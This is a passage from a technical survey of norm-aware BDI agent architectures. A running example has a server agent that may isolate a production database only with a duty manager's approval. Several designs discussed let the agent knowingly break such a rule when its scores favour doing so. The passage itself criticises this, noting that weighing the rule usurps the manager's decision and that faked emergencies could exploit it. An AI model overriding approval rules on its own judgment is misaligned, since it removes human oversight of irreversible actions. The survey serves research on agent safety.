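| zone 2 | zone 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| zone 3 | zone 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| zone 3 | zone 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| zone 4 | zone 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The top three rows show why the agent has to simulate the plan. When it starts, no prohibition is active and zone 2 looks like a good place to send people. But closing zone 1 makes zone 2 unsafe, which activates the prohibition just before the evacuation. An agent that checked only the norms in force when it committed would have found nothing wrong.

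The full score of a plan *p* also includes what its goal is worth:

utility(*p*) = base(*p*) + *f* × *f_w* − *v* × *v_w*

Here *f* and *v* are the numbers of norms fulfilled and violated, and *f_w* and *v_w* are the weights the designer gives to each fulfilment and violation. If base(*p*) and *f_w* are both zero, any plan with a foreseeable violation scores below zero, and the agent can discard it at once. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that with this setting the agent can't tell good compliant plans from poor ones, and can't override a norm even when no other plan would reach the goal. They also mention a softer option, a cap on the number of violations per plan. In *Nu-BDI*, an earlier paper on the same design by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, the agent could violate norms selectively and a few at a time if it could not reach its goal otherwise.

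In this simple form, *v_w* is the same for every norm. Isolating a live database without approval would therefore count against the server agent as much as filing a report in the wrong format. A designer would probably have to give each norm its own weight.

Two assumptions in the simulation matter more for R1 and R2. One is that actions always succeed, so the agent predicts that blocking the outside address will stop the leak even if the firewall has just rejected five attempts. With both weights set to 1 and equal base values, blocking scores 1 because it fulfils R2, while an unapproved isolation scores 0 because it fulfils R2 but violates R1. The agent will keep choosing to block unless something outside the scoring, such as a record of failed plans, removes that option.

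Actions in the simulation also have no duration. If the agent simulates plan B at 14:12, the approval given at 14:03 is still valid at every step, and the plan passes. But saving the logs might actually take two minutes, and the isolation would come a minute after the approval had lapsed.

Meneguzzi and colleagues tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical evacuation and concluded that the computation it needs stays within reasonable bounds. This result does not show how often such an agent breaks a norm when its actions can fail.

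### Rules that apply to a degree

All these designs treat a belief as either true or false. But the server agent may be only fairly sure that db-4 is a production server, and an agent in a burning building can only estimate how dangerous the building is. Criado and colleagues built n-BDI, which is distinct from the similarly named ν-BDI, for such agents. It gives every belief and desire a number between 0 and 1.

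In their main example, a firefighter must abort a rescue when it becomes too risky. The agent decides whether to obey in four steps:

1. *How important is the norm?* Three experts rate it 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent averages these and gives less weight to the expert who disagrees most with the others, which yields 0.64.
2. *How relevant is it now?* The agent multiplies the importance by its certainty that the situation is risky (0.5) and its certainty that it is acting as a firefighter (1). The result is 0.32.
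3. *How willing is the agent to comply?* It lists the expected consequences of obeying and of violating the norm. For each list it computes an average of how much it wants these consequences, weighted by their probability, and it subtracts the second average from the first.
4. *What does it now want?* If the willingness is above a threshold, the agent gains a desire to abort, with a strength equal to relevance times willingness.

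In step 3, aborting gives the firefighter a 0.5 chance of surviving, and continuing gives a 0.25 chance of saving another victim. The agent wants both outcomes with strength 1 and is indifferent to aborting itself. The willingness is therefore 0.5/1.5 − 0.25/1.25, or about 0.13. This exceeds the example's threshold of 0.05, so the agent adopts a desire to abort, with a strength of about 0.04, and leaves the building.

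Criado and colleagues tested the design in a simulated building, a square grid between 3 and 10 cells wide, in which a new fire breaks out at every step. They compared a firefighter that ignores the norm, one that always aborts when more than 31% of the neighbouring cells are burning, and three n-BDI firefighters with different desires. The "empathetic" one values its own life and the victims' lives equally, the "coward" values the victims' lives half as much as its own, and the "brave" one does the reverse. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of grid size, door size and number of victims:

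| Firefighter | Victims saved (% of those who could be) | Firefighter survives (%) | Success (product of the two, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96 | 22.49 | 22.48 |
| Fixed risk limit | 80.95 | 79.16 | 63.14 |
| n-BDI, empathetic | 87.83 | 76.80 | 66.76 |
| n-BDI, coward | 84.22 | 79.80 | 66.17 |
| n-BDI, brave | 99.87 | 36.46 | 36.41 |

The best n-BDI firefighter beats the fixed limit by 3.6 percentage points. Criado and colleagues call this a small improvement and expect a larger one with several firefighters, which they did not test. The improvement may come at least partly from better information rather than from reasoning about norms, because the n-BDI firefighters take into account how far away the door and the victims are, while the fixed limit uses only the fires next to the agent.

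The test also measures lives saved, not how often each firefighter obeyed the norm. The best clue to obedience is the brave firefighter, which has the same norm, with the same importance, as the empathetic one but places half as much value on its own life. That change cut its survival from 76.8% to 36.5%, presumably because it aborted much less often. An organisation using n-BDI therefore can't tell from a rule's wording how well an agent will keep it.

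Suppose the server agent applies this scheme to R1. Its desire to stop the leak has strength 1, it believes isolation has a 90% chance of stopping the leak, and it cares about nothing else. Violating R1 scores 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, and obeying it scores 0, so the agent's willingness to comply is −0.47 and it disregards the rule. If the company added a penalty that was certain to follow and that the agent disliked as much as it can dislike anything, violation would score (0.9 − 1)/2.9, or −0.03. Willingness would rise to 0.03, still below 0.08, the threshold that worked best in the fire test.

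The rule weakens further when the agent is unsure whether it applies. If the agent is only 60% sure that db-4 is a production server, R1 has 60% of its usual relevance, whereas a careful human operator would treat the same doubt as a reason to ask.

An earlier version of n-BDI, described in Criado, Argente and colleagues' *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, chooses between norms by their coherence, meaning how well they fit with the agent's other beliefs and norms. The agent builds a graph whose nodes are beliefs and norms. A link between two nodes has a positive weight if they support each other and a negative weight if they clash. The agent then splits the nodes into an accepted and a rejected set to satisfy as much of the total weight as possible. If R1 forbade the isolation with strength 0.9 and R2 demanded it with strength 0.7, the link between them would have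 a weight of −0.7, the negative of the smaller strength, and the best split would usually accept only one of them.

This handles clashes and expired norms with one mechanism. But the outcome for R1 could depend on beliefs several links away and would then be hard for the company to predict. The paper includes no evaluation, and the version in the fire test uses the willingness calculation instead, so the results above are not evidence about coherence.

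### Turning each rule into a goal

Most of these designs require changes to the program that runs the agent. Winikoff and colleagues wanted a method that works with existing BDI languages, and they found it in the goal-plan tree. Their idea is to turn each norm into a goal of its own, with one plan for violating the norm, one for conforming to it, and one for when it doesn't apply. The engineer proceeds in four steps:

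1. Write the norm in the five ADICO parts and turn it into a goal with these plans. For a "must", the conforming plan contains the required action and the violating plan is empty. For a "must not", the violating plan contains the forbidden action and the conforming plan is empty.
2. Link this goal into the agent's existing tree. For a "must", the link goes where the agent can still take the extra step. For a "must not", the norm's goal replaces every occurrence of the forbidden action.
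3. Attach "valuings" to the plans. These are labels such as "slow" or "costs 2", and the label on the violating plan comes from the norm's "or else" part.
4. Define preferences over the labels. When the agent has to choose, it picks a plan to which it prefers no other.

The preferences don't have to be numeric or rank every option. The only requirements are that no option is preferred to itself and that the preferences contain no cycles.

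The running example is an agent that has to get to work. It can walk if the distance is short, drive if it has a car (cost 2), take a shared ride (cost 3) or use public transport. A passenger on public transport must have a ticket or pay a fine. The ticket costs 1, and the expected fine is 1.5, which already allows for the chance of not getting caught. The agent prefers faster options and uses cost to decide between equally fast ones. An agent that values sustainability treats public transport as one step faster than it is, which puts it level with driving.

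One more number decides whether the agent buys a ticket. The fare supports a public service, so the agent multiplies its price by a weight that reflects how much it values public goods. A weight below 1 makes the fare feel cheaper:

- With a weight of 0.5, the ticket counts as 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. This is less than 1.5, so the agent adds a step to its plan and buys the ticket.
- With a weight of 2, the ticket counts as 1 × 2 = 2. This is more than 1.5, so the agent travels without one.

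The switch happens at a weight of 1.5. An agent with a weight of 1.2 doesn't value public goods, but it still buys a ticket because the fine would cost more. The violating plan also has the label "reputation loss", but the example's preferences compare only speed and cost, so the label has no effect.

The norm can also change the choice of transport. An agent that doesn't know about tickets thinks public transport is free. Once it learns about them, it drives if it has a car and driving costs less than both the ticket and the fine. An agent that doesn't value sustainability takes the car or a shared ride anyway because they are faster, so it never considers whether to buy a ticket.

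R1 fits the "must not" pattern well. Here is an illustrative version, in which "approved" means approved within the last 10 minutes:

```
goal: r1(S)                     replaces every isolate(S)
 |
 +-- violate          [if production(S), not approved(S)]    isolate(S)
 +-- conform          [if production(S), not approved(S)]    do nothing
 +-- not applicable   [otherwise]                            isolate(S)
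```

The agent reaches the goal r1 after saving the logs, immediately before the isolation. If the approval has lapsed since the agent adopted plan B, the agent finds out in time to stop. It would miss the lapse if it tested R1 only once, when adopting the plan.

If the agent conforms by doing nothing, plan B goes on to check whether the leak has stopped. It hasn't, so the plan fails and the agent has to look for another. The engineer could add a more useful fourth plan that pages the duty manager, waits for approval and then isolates the server. Winikoff and colleagues extend a norm in this way for passengers with reduced fares, who can break the rule either by having no ticket or by having a reduced ticket without the card that entitles them to it. The company also has to fill in R1's empty "or else", or the violating plan will carry no penalty for the breach.

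Winikoff and colleagues compare their method with earlier ones on four features. The earlier methods include N-2APL and its extension N-Jason, which schedule an agent's work by priorities and deadlines. NBDI lets an agent consider norms when it selects goals. JaCaMo notifies an agent of its obligations but leaves the reasoning to the programmer. Social commitments are promises between agents and usually carry no sanctions.

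| System | Adds steps to comply | Can violate knowingly | Norms affect choice of plan | Runs on unmodified BDI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and Luck | no | no | only by suppressing plans | no |
| N-2APL | no | yes | no | no |
| N-Jason | no | yes | yes | no |
| NBDI | no | yes | yes | no |
| ν-BDI | no | yes | yes | no |
| JaCaMo | no | yes | no | no |
| Social commitments | no | no | yes | yes |
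| Winikoff and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first "no" for Meneguzzi and Luck means that, although their agents do gain goals from obligations, they have no way to insert a step, such as buying a ticket, into a plan they were already going to use.

Winikoff and colleagues support the new method with the transport example, which has working code in the BDI language Jason, and a handful of variations. In one variation, an agent fails to reach the office and works from home instead, although this breaks a rule about office days. They have not yet built a larger system or measured how much the extra reasoning slows an agent down. The method also has trouble with rules that forbid a state rather than an action, because ordinary BDI software cannot predict which plans would lead to that state.

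The weakest point for R1 is step 2, where the developer has to find by hand every place where the agent might isolate a server. If the developer misses one, or if a plan shuts down a switch with three production servers behind it, the agent breaks R1 without reaching the goal that represents the rule. Winikoff and colleagues consider automating this search, but that would require a description of what every action does, and they aren't sure that the benefit is worth the work.

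### Should an agent be able to break a rule knowingly?

The comparison above treats the ability to violate a norm as a feature, though many people who run databases would consider it a fault. The alternative is *regimentation*, building the system so that breaking the rule is impossible.

Those who favour flexibility point out that rules meet situations their writers didn't foresee. Winikoff and colleagues mention people who left home during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they had to see their family. Meneguzzi and colleagues imagine unmanned vehicles searching a disaster area under rules about altitude and right of way. They think a vehicle that finds a critically ill survivor should break these rules if the rescue requires it. Criado and colleagues add that always obeying norms may be fine in a static environment, but a norm can lose its purpose when the environment changes.

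Rules can also conflict, as R1 and R2 do when the manager is silent and blocking keeps failing. To choose between them, an agent must be able to represent a breach of each rule. It can then compare the two breaches, choose the less harmful one and prepare the report that has to follow.

Broersen and colleagues discuss the more general objection that computer programs already model ideal behaviour and should never violate a rule, just as they should never fail. They answer that agents are autonomous, so their desires can outweigh their obligations. This is a good reason to include violations when modelling people, though it gives a company little reason to want them in its server agent.

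A fine works on human passengers because they have to pay it. The server agent has no money or career to lose, so the penalty for breaking R1 is a number that an engineer typed in, and whether the agent obeys depends on that number and a few others. In the transport example, changing one weight from 0.5 to 2 made a paying passenger dodge the fare, even though the norm, the price and the fine stayed the same.

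R1 exists because the company wants a person to decide whether customers should lose a live database. If the agent weighs R1 against the damage from a leak, it is making the decision that the rule reserves for the duty manager, however sensibly it does so.

The agent may also be wrong about the leak. Suppose a colleague has moved the nightly backup to a new address and forgotten to tell anyone. The agent sees customer records going to an unfamiliar destination, concludes that breaking R1 is justified, and takes the database offline unnecessarily. The manager might have known about the backup. An attacker who learns that the agent will break R1 in an emergency can fake one to make it take the database offline. The monitor that David and colleagues designed for penetration tests doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks forbidden actions even when the agent believes they are necessary.

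Under regimentation, if the leak is real and the manager is asleep, the agent can't stop customer data from flowing out. Regimentation also suits R1 better than R2, since blocking actions can't make an agent meet a deadline.

An organisation can treat its rules differently. In their paper on coherence, Criado and colleagues describe a simulated market for water rights in Spain that handles some norms by regimentation, others by penalties, and others by complaints and arbitration. A company could likewise make some of the agent's rules absolute and let it weigh the rest. The absolute rules must never conflict with each other, or the agent will eventually have no permitted option. An agent can always obey a prohibition on its actions by doing nothing, so R1 can be absolute if the agent can weigh R2.

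The designs differ in how easily they allow this split:

- In BOID, the engineer can rank R1 above R2, but all obligations have to stand on the same side of all desires. The agent can't put R1 above its desires and R2 below them.
- In ν-BDI, the agent can first throw out every plan that would break R1 and then rank the others by their scores. Meneguzzi and colleagues note in passing that blocking plans in this way is possible.
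- In n-BDI everything is a matter of degree, so the engineer would have to enforce R1 outside the agent's reasoning.
- In the method of Winikoff and colleagues, the engineer can delete the violating plan from the goal r1. The agent then has no way to isolate an unapproved production server, provided that every isolation goes through that goal and the agent's beliefs about approvals are right.

Giving R1 a very large weight doesn't make it absolute. Suppose that in ν-BDI a breach of R1 carries a penalty of 100 points and stopping a leak is worth 20. The agent will respect R1 as long as these numbers stay the same. If someone later raises the value of stopping a leak to 150, perhaps after a costly incident, the agent will start to isolate servers without approval, even though nobody has changed R1.

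The company can add an exception to an absolute R1, such as the one for leaks that have lasted 12 minutes, without leaving the decision to the agent, because people will have decided in advance when isolation without approval is acceptable. In an emergency that no exception covers, the agent will leave the server online, even if the duty manager would have approved isolating it.

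## Looking ahead and checking several intentions together

A plan can pass its check when the agent commits to it and still lead to a breach. Some of its steps are sub-goals, and the agent chooses plans for these only when it reaches them. An action may have a side effect that puts the system in a forbidden state. The agent also usually pursues several intentions at once, and these can delay or damage one another.

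To extend the illustration, suppose a backup of db-4 is running when the server agent detects the leak, and it needs another 10 minutes. Blocking the outside address has failed, so the agent has to isolate the server. Getting the duty manager's approval takes 5 minutes and the isolation takes 2. Counting in minutes from detection, the two obvious orders are:

| Order | Leak contained at | Backup | R2 |
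|---|---|---|---|
| finish the backup, then ask and isolate | 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 | completes | broken |
| ask and isolate at once | 5 + 2 = 7 | cut off | kept |

Neither plan breaks a rule when the agent checks it alone. The trouble comes from running both on one server.

### Rules about states

Most agent platforms don't help much with looking ahead or checking intentions together. Winikoff, in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, calls them "surprisingly naive" about how goals affect each other. A standard platform treats an action as a command to send and has no information about what the command changes. If an agent shuts down a switch with three production servers behind it, it learns of the effect on those servers only afterwards, from telemetry.

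Suppose the company adds the rule "no production server may be offline without a valid approval". To obey it, the agent has to know in advance which actions take servers offline. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to a prohibited state, rather than the state itself. This often works, but it doesn't cover other ways of reaching the state that the engineer forgot.

Forbidding the action also differs from forbidding the state. If the manager approves at minute 5 and the agent isolates db-4 immediately, it has permanently complied with R1. But the approval lapses at minute 15, and if db-4 is still offline then, the agent breaks the state rule without taking any new action.

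*Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024) provides a notation for such rules, with three operators:

- F φ means that φ holds at some point in the future.
- ψ U φ means that φ holds at some point and ψ holds in every state before it.
- G ψ means that ψ holds in every state from now on.

The new rule becomes G(not offline(S) or approved(S)). The notation has no clock, so R2 needs an extra statement, "late", that turns true at minute 15. R2 is then (not late) U (not leaking(db-4)).

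An invariant such as G ψ restricts the choice and execution of other plans but has no plan of its own, so it has no obvious place in a goal-plan tree. PRS, an early BDI system, accepted invariants, but the developer had to write the code that upheld them. In the 2024 design, the agent upholds invariants itself. But each goal, including each invariant, has a utility, and the agent tries to maximise the total, so it may give up an invariant for something worth more.

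### Summaries passed up the tree

To keep a state rule, an agent needs to know what its goals can lead to. Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, worked on this problem using "summary information", which lists the definite and possible effects of every goal and plan. De Silva, Sardina and Padgham, in *Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, give a method for computing such lists automatically. The engineer first writes down which facts each action makes true or false. A program then works up the tree from the actions:

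1. An action's definite effects are the ones the engineer listed.
2. An effect of one step in a plan is a definite effect of the plan if no later step might undo it. If a later step might undo it, the effect is only possible. If a later step is certain to undo it, the program leaves it out.
3. A goal's definite effects are those that all its plans share. Its possible effects include everything that at least one plan might bring about.

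For the server agent's tree, leaving out the final check that the leak has stopped, this gives:

| Part of the tree | Definite effects | Other possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| plan A (block) | address blocked | none |
| plan B (isolate) | logs saved, db-4 isolated | none |
| goal stop_leak | none | address blocked, logs saved, db-4 isolated |

The last row shows, before the agent has chosen any plan, that the goal may end in isolation but doesn't have to. The company could use this to page the duty manager early. In the scheme of Thangarajah and colleagues, when a goal is certain to conflict with an agent's other goals, the agent suspends it until it is safe to pursue.

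The plan summary in step 2 can omit states that matter for state rules, because it leaves out those that hold only partway through the plan. In an example from de Silva and colleagues, a Mars rover picks up a soil sample, analyses it and drops it. The summary omits "has a soil sample" because it is no longer true at the end. Similarly, the summary of a plan that took db-4 offline, patched it and reconnected it would show no offline period, although customers had lost their database for a while. A checker for forbidden states needs to count effects that arise at any stage, including ones that later disappear, as Yao, de Silva and Logan note that Thangarajah and colleagues do, in *Reasoning about the Executability of Goal-Plan Trees*.

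Yao and colleagues also allow actions with several possible outcomes. An effect is "necessary" if every outcome includes it and "contingent" otherwise. Since the firewall may reject the change, "address blocked" should be a contingent effect of plan A. A simulation that assumes actions always succeed, like the one in ν-BDI, would not account for a rejection.

In their goal-plan trees, an action can also have an in-condition, a fact that must stay true while the action runs. If it becomes false, the action fails. The backup's in-condition is that db-4 is reachable. Isolation makes db-4 unreachable, so a scheduler that enforces in-conditions won't run the two at the same time.

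The method of de Silva and colleagues runs in polynomial time in the size of the plan and action libraries, and the effects it labels definite are always correctly labelled. It requires a library without recursion, so a plan can't retry by posting its own goal again. It can also list possible effects that can't occur. In one of their examples, an agent goes for drinks after work on Fridays and then travels home. It can't choose the driving plan, which requires it to be sober, but the summary still lists "fuel used" as a possible effect. The server agent could therefore receive warnings about breaches that can't happen. Because the summaries contain no durations, they also can't show that containment after the backup would finish at minute 17.

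### Goals that keep something true

A maintenance goal is a state for the agent to preserve, unlike an ordinary goal, which is a state to reach. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defines a maintenance goal by its name, the condition to maintain, the plans that can restore it, and a time after which the agent drops the goal.

The server agent could use a maintenance goal to keep its approval valid while an isolation is pending. The recovery plan is to ask the manager again. A *reactive* agent acts only when the condition fails. If the approval lapses at minute 15 and a reply takes 5 minutes, the agent has no valid approval until minute 20. The engineer can prevent this by choosing a more cautious condition, such as "the approval has more than 5 minutes left". The agent then asks at minute 10, even if it is about to isolate the server and doesn't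 need a new approval. A *proactive* agent predicts whether its intentions will break the condition, and asks early only if they will.

Wu and colleagues note that a 2006 method for proactive maintenance goals assumed recovery plans never disturb other intentions. That may be true when the recovery plan is to page the manager, but it fails if the condition to maintain is "no customer data is leaking" and the plan is to isolate db-4 in the middle of a backup. Wu and colleagues' scheduler can avoid such clashes by interleaving recovery plans with the agent's other work.

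The test used a simulated rover with a battery of 40 units, which had to visit random cells in a 20-by-20 grid. Each move used one unit, and the rover could recharge at a depot in the centre. The reactive rovers had to keep more than 20 units, roughly the amount needed to get home from the farthest corner. The proactive rovers only had to keep more than they needed to get home from their current position.

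Over 100 runs, the proactive rovers used less power on average than the reactive ones, and the new scheduler used less than the 2006 method, especially when there were many places to visit. Part of the saving came from merging identical moves that served different goals.

Every rover reached all its goals, so the comparison concerns efficiency and doesn't show how often a maintenance condition fails when the agent predicts badly. A maintenance goal also doesn't work as a ban in this scheduler, because an agent whose reactive condition has failed may still choose to continue with its other goals.

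A reactive maintenance goal takes little computation because the agent only tests a condition on each turn of its loop. For a proactive one, the agent must make a prediction, either from summaries or from a search.

### Searching through possible futures

CANPlan, a BDI language that de Silva and colleagues use, has built-in search. An engineer can wrap part of a program in the Plan construct. Before each real step, the agent then simulates the rest of that part to check that there is still at least one way to finish it. If the engineer puts a test for a valid approval before the isolation, and the simulation finds no way to pass it, the agent won't even start saving the logs.

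The simulation guarantees a way to finish only if nothing outside the agent interferes, and the computation it needs can grow quickly. If a plan has five sub-goals in a row, each with three simple plans, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 ways to carry it out, and in the worst case the agent has to try them all. A summary needs only 15 entries, one for each simple plan.

Bounded lookahead limits this computation by sampling. The scheduler of Wu and colleagues uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It builds a tree of possible next actions, simulates random continuations from them, and uses the results to choose which branches to explore further. After a fixed number of simulations, it returns the best action found. In the rover test, the limit was 100 rounds of 10 simulations for each decision. Because the scheduler chooses between single actions from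 all the agent's intentions, its simulations can show that isolating db-4 now would ruin the backup.

The engineer has to supply goal-plan trees and the effects of actions, and can then choose how much computation the search uses. Because the search samples possible continuations, it can miss rare breaches. If one in a thousand random continuations contained a breach, 1,000 independent simulations would miss it about 37% of the time. The tree search directs its samples, so its miss rate would differ, but finding no breach still doesn't prove that none is possible.

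### Scheduling by deadline and sanction

R2 is a deadline, and an agent can't tell whether it will meet a deadline unless it knows how long its plans take. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) describes N-2APL, a language in which every plan has a duration, assumed to be fixed and known in advance. The organisation issues each obligation with a deadline and a sanction, and the obligation becomes a goal whose priority reflects how much the agent wants to avoid the sanction. Prohibitions get their priority in the same way.

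Priorities in N-2APL are ranks, so avoiding one serious sanction always matters more than any number of less important goals. In a design that adds up points, enough small gains can outweigh an important rule.

Some plans are "atomic", meaning that the agent may not run them at the same time as other atomic plans. The scheduler goes through all plans in descending order of priority:

1. It drops a plan if one of its actions has a prohibited effect and the prohibition has a higher priority than the plan.
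2. It schedules a non-atomic plan to run in parallel with the others if the plan can finish by its deadline.
3. It fits an atomic plan into a queue ordered by deadline, provided that this plan and all those already in the queue still finish on time. Otherwise it drops the plan.

Suppose the backup has to finish by minute 12, and both the backup and the 7-minute containment plan are atomic. If R2 outranks the backup, the scheduler accepts containment first, and containment finishes at minute 7. The backup needs 10 minutes, so it would finish at minute 17, after its deadline, and the scheduler drops it. If the backup outranks R2, the scheduler keeps the backup and drops containment.

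Dropping containment is reasonable in N-2APL because the agent can no longer avoid the sanction. But it would be disastrous for the company, because the leak would continue after minute 15 with no plan to stop it. The company would have to add a second obligation, to stop the leak as soon as possible once R2 has failed.

The prohibition test pools the effects of all the actions in a plan and ignores their order. If the company forbids the state "db-4 isolated", the test flags even a plan that gets approval before isolating db-4. The engineer can avoid this by defining approved and unapproved isolation as two actions with different effects, and prohibiting only the effect of the unapproved one.

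The scheduler's running time grows with the square of the number of plans, but the schedule may not be the best one. Alechina and colleagues give an example with three atomic plans of equal priority, where the first fits with neither of the others but the second and third fit together. The best choice is the second and third, but the first alone also meets their standard. Always finding the best set is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

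Alechina and colleagues prove that several natural extensions make the problem just as hard. One gives prohibitions real-time deadlines. R1 needs something similar, since the manager's approval lifts its prohibition for 10 minutes.

Another extension, which the server agent could use, is to allow atomic parts inside a larger plan. Asking the manager doesn't disturb the backup, so only the isolation has to wait. The agent could ask at minute 0, receive approval at minute 5, let the backup finish at minute 10 and isolate db-4 by minute 12. This follows both rules and preserves the backup. N-2APL can't plan it as a single intention because each plan must be either wholly atomic or wholly non-atomic.

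An engineer could work around this by making the request and the isolation separate goals. When the approval arrives at minute 5, the agent schedules a 2-minute isolation after the remaining 5 minutes of backup. But at minute 0, it has no assurance that it can meet R2.

All of these times depend on the durations being known. A firewall command may take a predictable time, but a duty manager's reply doesn't. If the reply comes after minute 13, the isolation will finish too late regardless of the schedule.

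*N-Jason* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) added similar scheduling to the BDI language Jason and also let a running agent recognise rules it had never seen before. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) explains that this works only if the new rule concerns an action the agent already knows. If the company ordered the agent to "notify the privacy officer within 10 minutes" during the leak, the agent could schedule this only if it already had a notification action.

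The methods detect different problems in the example:

| Method | What the engineer supplies | Computing cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | effects and in-conditions of actions | polynomial for the basic method | stopping the leak may require isolation, which would interrupt the backup |
| Maintenance goal | a condition and recovery plans | one test per turn, or a prediction | the approval is about to lapse |
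| Full lookahead | effects of actions, and tests for the rules | can multiply with each choice | no permitted way to finish containment remains |
| Sampled lookahead | effects of actions, goal-plan trees and a budget | set by the budget | isolating now ruins the backup, if a simulation reaches that case |
| N-2APL | durations, deadlines, priorities and effects | quadratic in the number of plans | containment after the backup ends at minute 17 |

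### Weighing whole plans

All these methods work with plans that a programmer has already written. Shams and colleagues let the agent build its own plans out of single actions and compare them as wholes. Each action has preconditions, effects and a duration, each goal has a value, and each norm has a cost for violating it. The utility of a plan π is

utility(π) = (total value of the goals π achieves) − (total cost of the norms π violates)

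They write the problem as a logic program, and a solver searches for the plans with the highest utility. In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18. If the agent detects poison in the water, it must stop distribution within 2 time units or incur a penalty of 10. A plan that achieves both goals but leaves the water on scores 25 + 18 − 10 = 33, while one that turns the water off but achieves only the camp scores 18. The agent would therefore choose the first plan over the second and keep distributing poisoned water.

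The method does well on the server example because actions can overlap unless their conditions or effects contradict each other. Suppose containing the leak is worth 30, completing the backup is worth 20, and breaking R2 costs 50:

| Plan | Contained at | Goals | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finish the backup, then ask and isolate | 17 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| ask and isolate, give up the backup | 7 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
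| ask during the backup, isolate afterwards | 12 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The solver finds the third plan even if no engineer has thought of it, whereas an agent that picks one plan for each goal finds it only if someone has divided the work in the right places.

Norms in this system apply only to actions, so it doesn't directly handle the rule about offline servers. It also counts a goal as achieved if the desired state holds even for a moment, so an agent could get full credit for stopping the leak and then let it start again.

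The search can be enormous. If an agent can start one of six actions or none in each minute of a 15-minute plan, there are 7¹⁵ combinations, or about 4.7 trillion. A good solver rules out most of these without trying each one, but the engineer still has to find a suitable maximum plan length by experiment. Shams and colleagues prove that their program finds all the valid plans and no others, and describe the implementation as a proof of concept.

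Besides speed, a company may prefer a plan library because its staff can read every plan in it before the agent goes into service, whereas a solver may produce a plan that nobody has seen until the agent carries it out.

If circumstances change, Shams and colleagues' agent can plan again from the current state. But if the manager still hasn't answered at minute 13, every remaining plan breaks R1 or R2, and which rule the agent breaks depends largely on the penalties assigned to them.

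## Keeping beliefs current with telemetry

Every check described so far relies on the agent's beliefs, which come from telemetry that arrives late, has gaps and is sometimes wrong. If the belief store still holds an approval that the duty manager has withdrawn, a correct check of R1 will let the agent isolate db-4.

### From a sensor to a belief

Suppose the server agent's 30-second status messages also report server roles and approvals. A fact goes through five steps before it becomes a belief, and an error at any of them can give a correct rule check a false input:

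| Step | What goes wrong | What the rule check gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | the manager withdraws an approval at 14:08:05, just after the 14:08:00 reading | R1: the approval looks valid until the next reading |
| Transmission | an approval from 14:03 arrives at 14:06, and the agent dates it by its arrival | R1: the approval seems to last until 14:16 instead of 14:13 |
| Filtering | the agent believes a backup is running, so its filter discards heavy outbound traffic as normal | R2: there seems to be no leak |
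| Conversion to symbols | a server counts as "production" if it has over 100 customer connections, and at night db-4 has 80 | R1 seems not to apply to db-4 |
| Belief revision | db-5 takes over db-4's customers, but the agent records only that db-4 has left production | R1 seems not to apply to db-5 |

R2's 15 minutes start when the agent detects the leak, so an agent that misses the leak because of the filtering error never breaks R2, however much data leaves the company.

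In *Stream-based perception for cognitive agents in mobile ecosystems*, Dötterl, Bruns and colleagues (2019) built filtering and conversion into BDI agents that run on smartphones. Each percept has a type, a creation time and a list of values. The creation time prevents the transmission error in the table if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree.

Their filter uses rules called "expectations". If the agent believes that its user is cycling, it accepts a GPS position only if that position is within 20 metres of another from the previous two seconds, which allows speeds up to 36 km/h. But this makes the filter depend on a belief. If the user has got into a car doing 50 km/h and the phone takes a reading every two seconds, the positions are about 28 metres apart, so the agent rejects them and loses the evidence that the user is no longer cycling.

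Rules called "interpretations" then turn readings into something the agent can reason about. Under one such rule, the user has moved if the last two positions are more than a metre apart. GPS errors of several metres are common, so a stationary phone can count as having moved unless a filter has smoothed the data. Dötterl and colleagues also describe an earlier idea, the percept buffer, which merges or summarises readings so that a fast stream doesn't overwhelm a slow reasoner. The wrong summary can hide a breach. For example, an hourly average may not show a two-minute leak.

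Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a separate program, the *abstraction engine*, to convert sensor data into beliefs. They developed it for satellites, whose control systems work with numbers such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3", while the BDI agent needs statements such as "a thruster is broken". All sensor data goes through the abstraction engine, which writes the statements into a set of beliefs it shares with the agent.

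This makes the engine's thresholds part of every rule that uses its output. Suppose the server agent adopts the belief "leaking" when more than 5 megabytes a minute go to an unfamiliar address. If an engineer raises the threshold to 50 to reduce false alarms, R2 stops covering slow leaks, even though its text stays the same. A company that reviews changes to its rules should therefore review changes to the thresholds too.

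Missing data can also mislead an agent, as with the server that nobody entered in the inventory. In one of the example programs by Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a grid for people under rubble. It believes the area is empty if it believes every square on its map is empty. If the map failed to load, there would be no squares to check, so this condition would be met and the robot would conclude that it can leave.

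### Correcting a mistake and following a change

New telemetry can contradict a belief because the belief was wrong all along or because the world has changed. Logicians call the correction of a mistake *revision* and the response to a change *update*. The standard theory of revision, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, assumes that the agent's knowledge changes but the world does not, as *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* explains. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that AGM's postulates must be changed drastically to describe update.

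Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, illustrate the difference with a basket that holds either an apple or a banana:

- *Revision:* the agent learns that the basket does not contain a banana. It concludes that the basket contains an apple.
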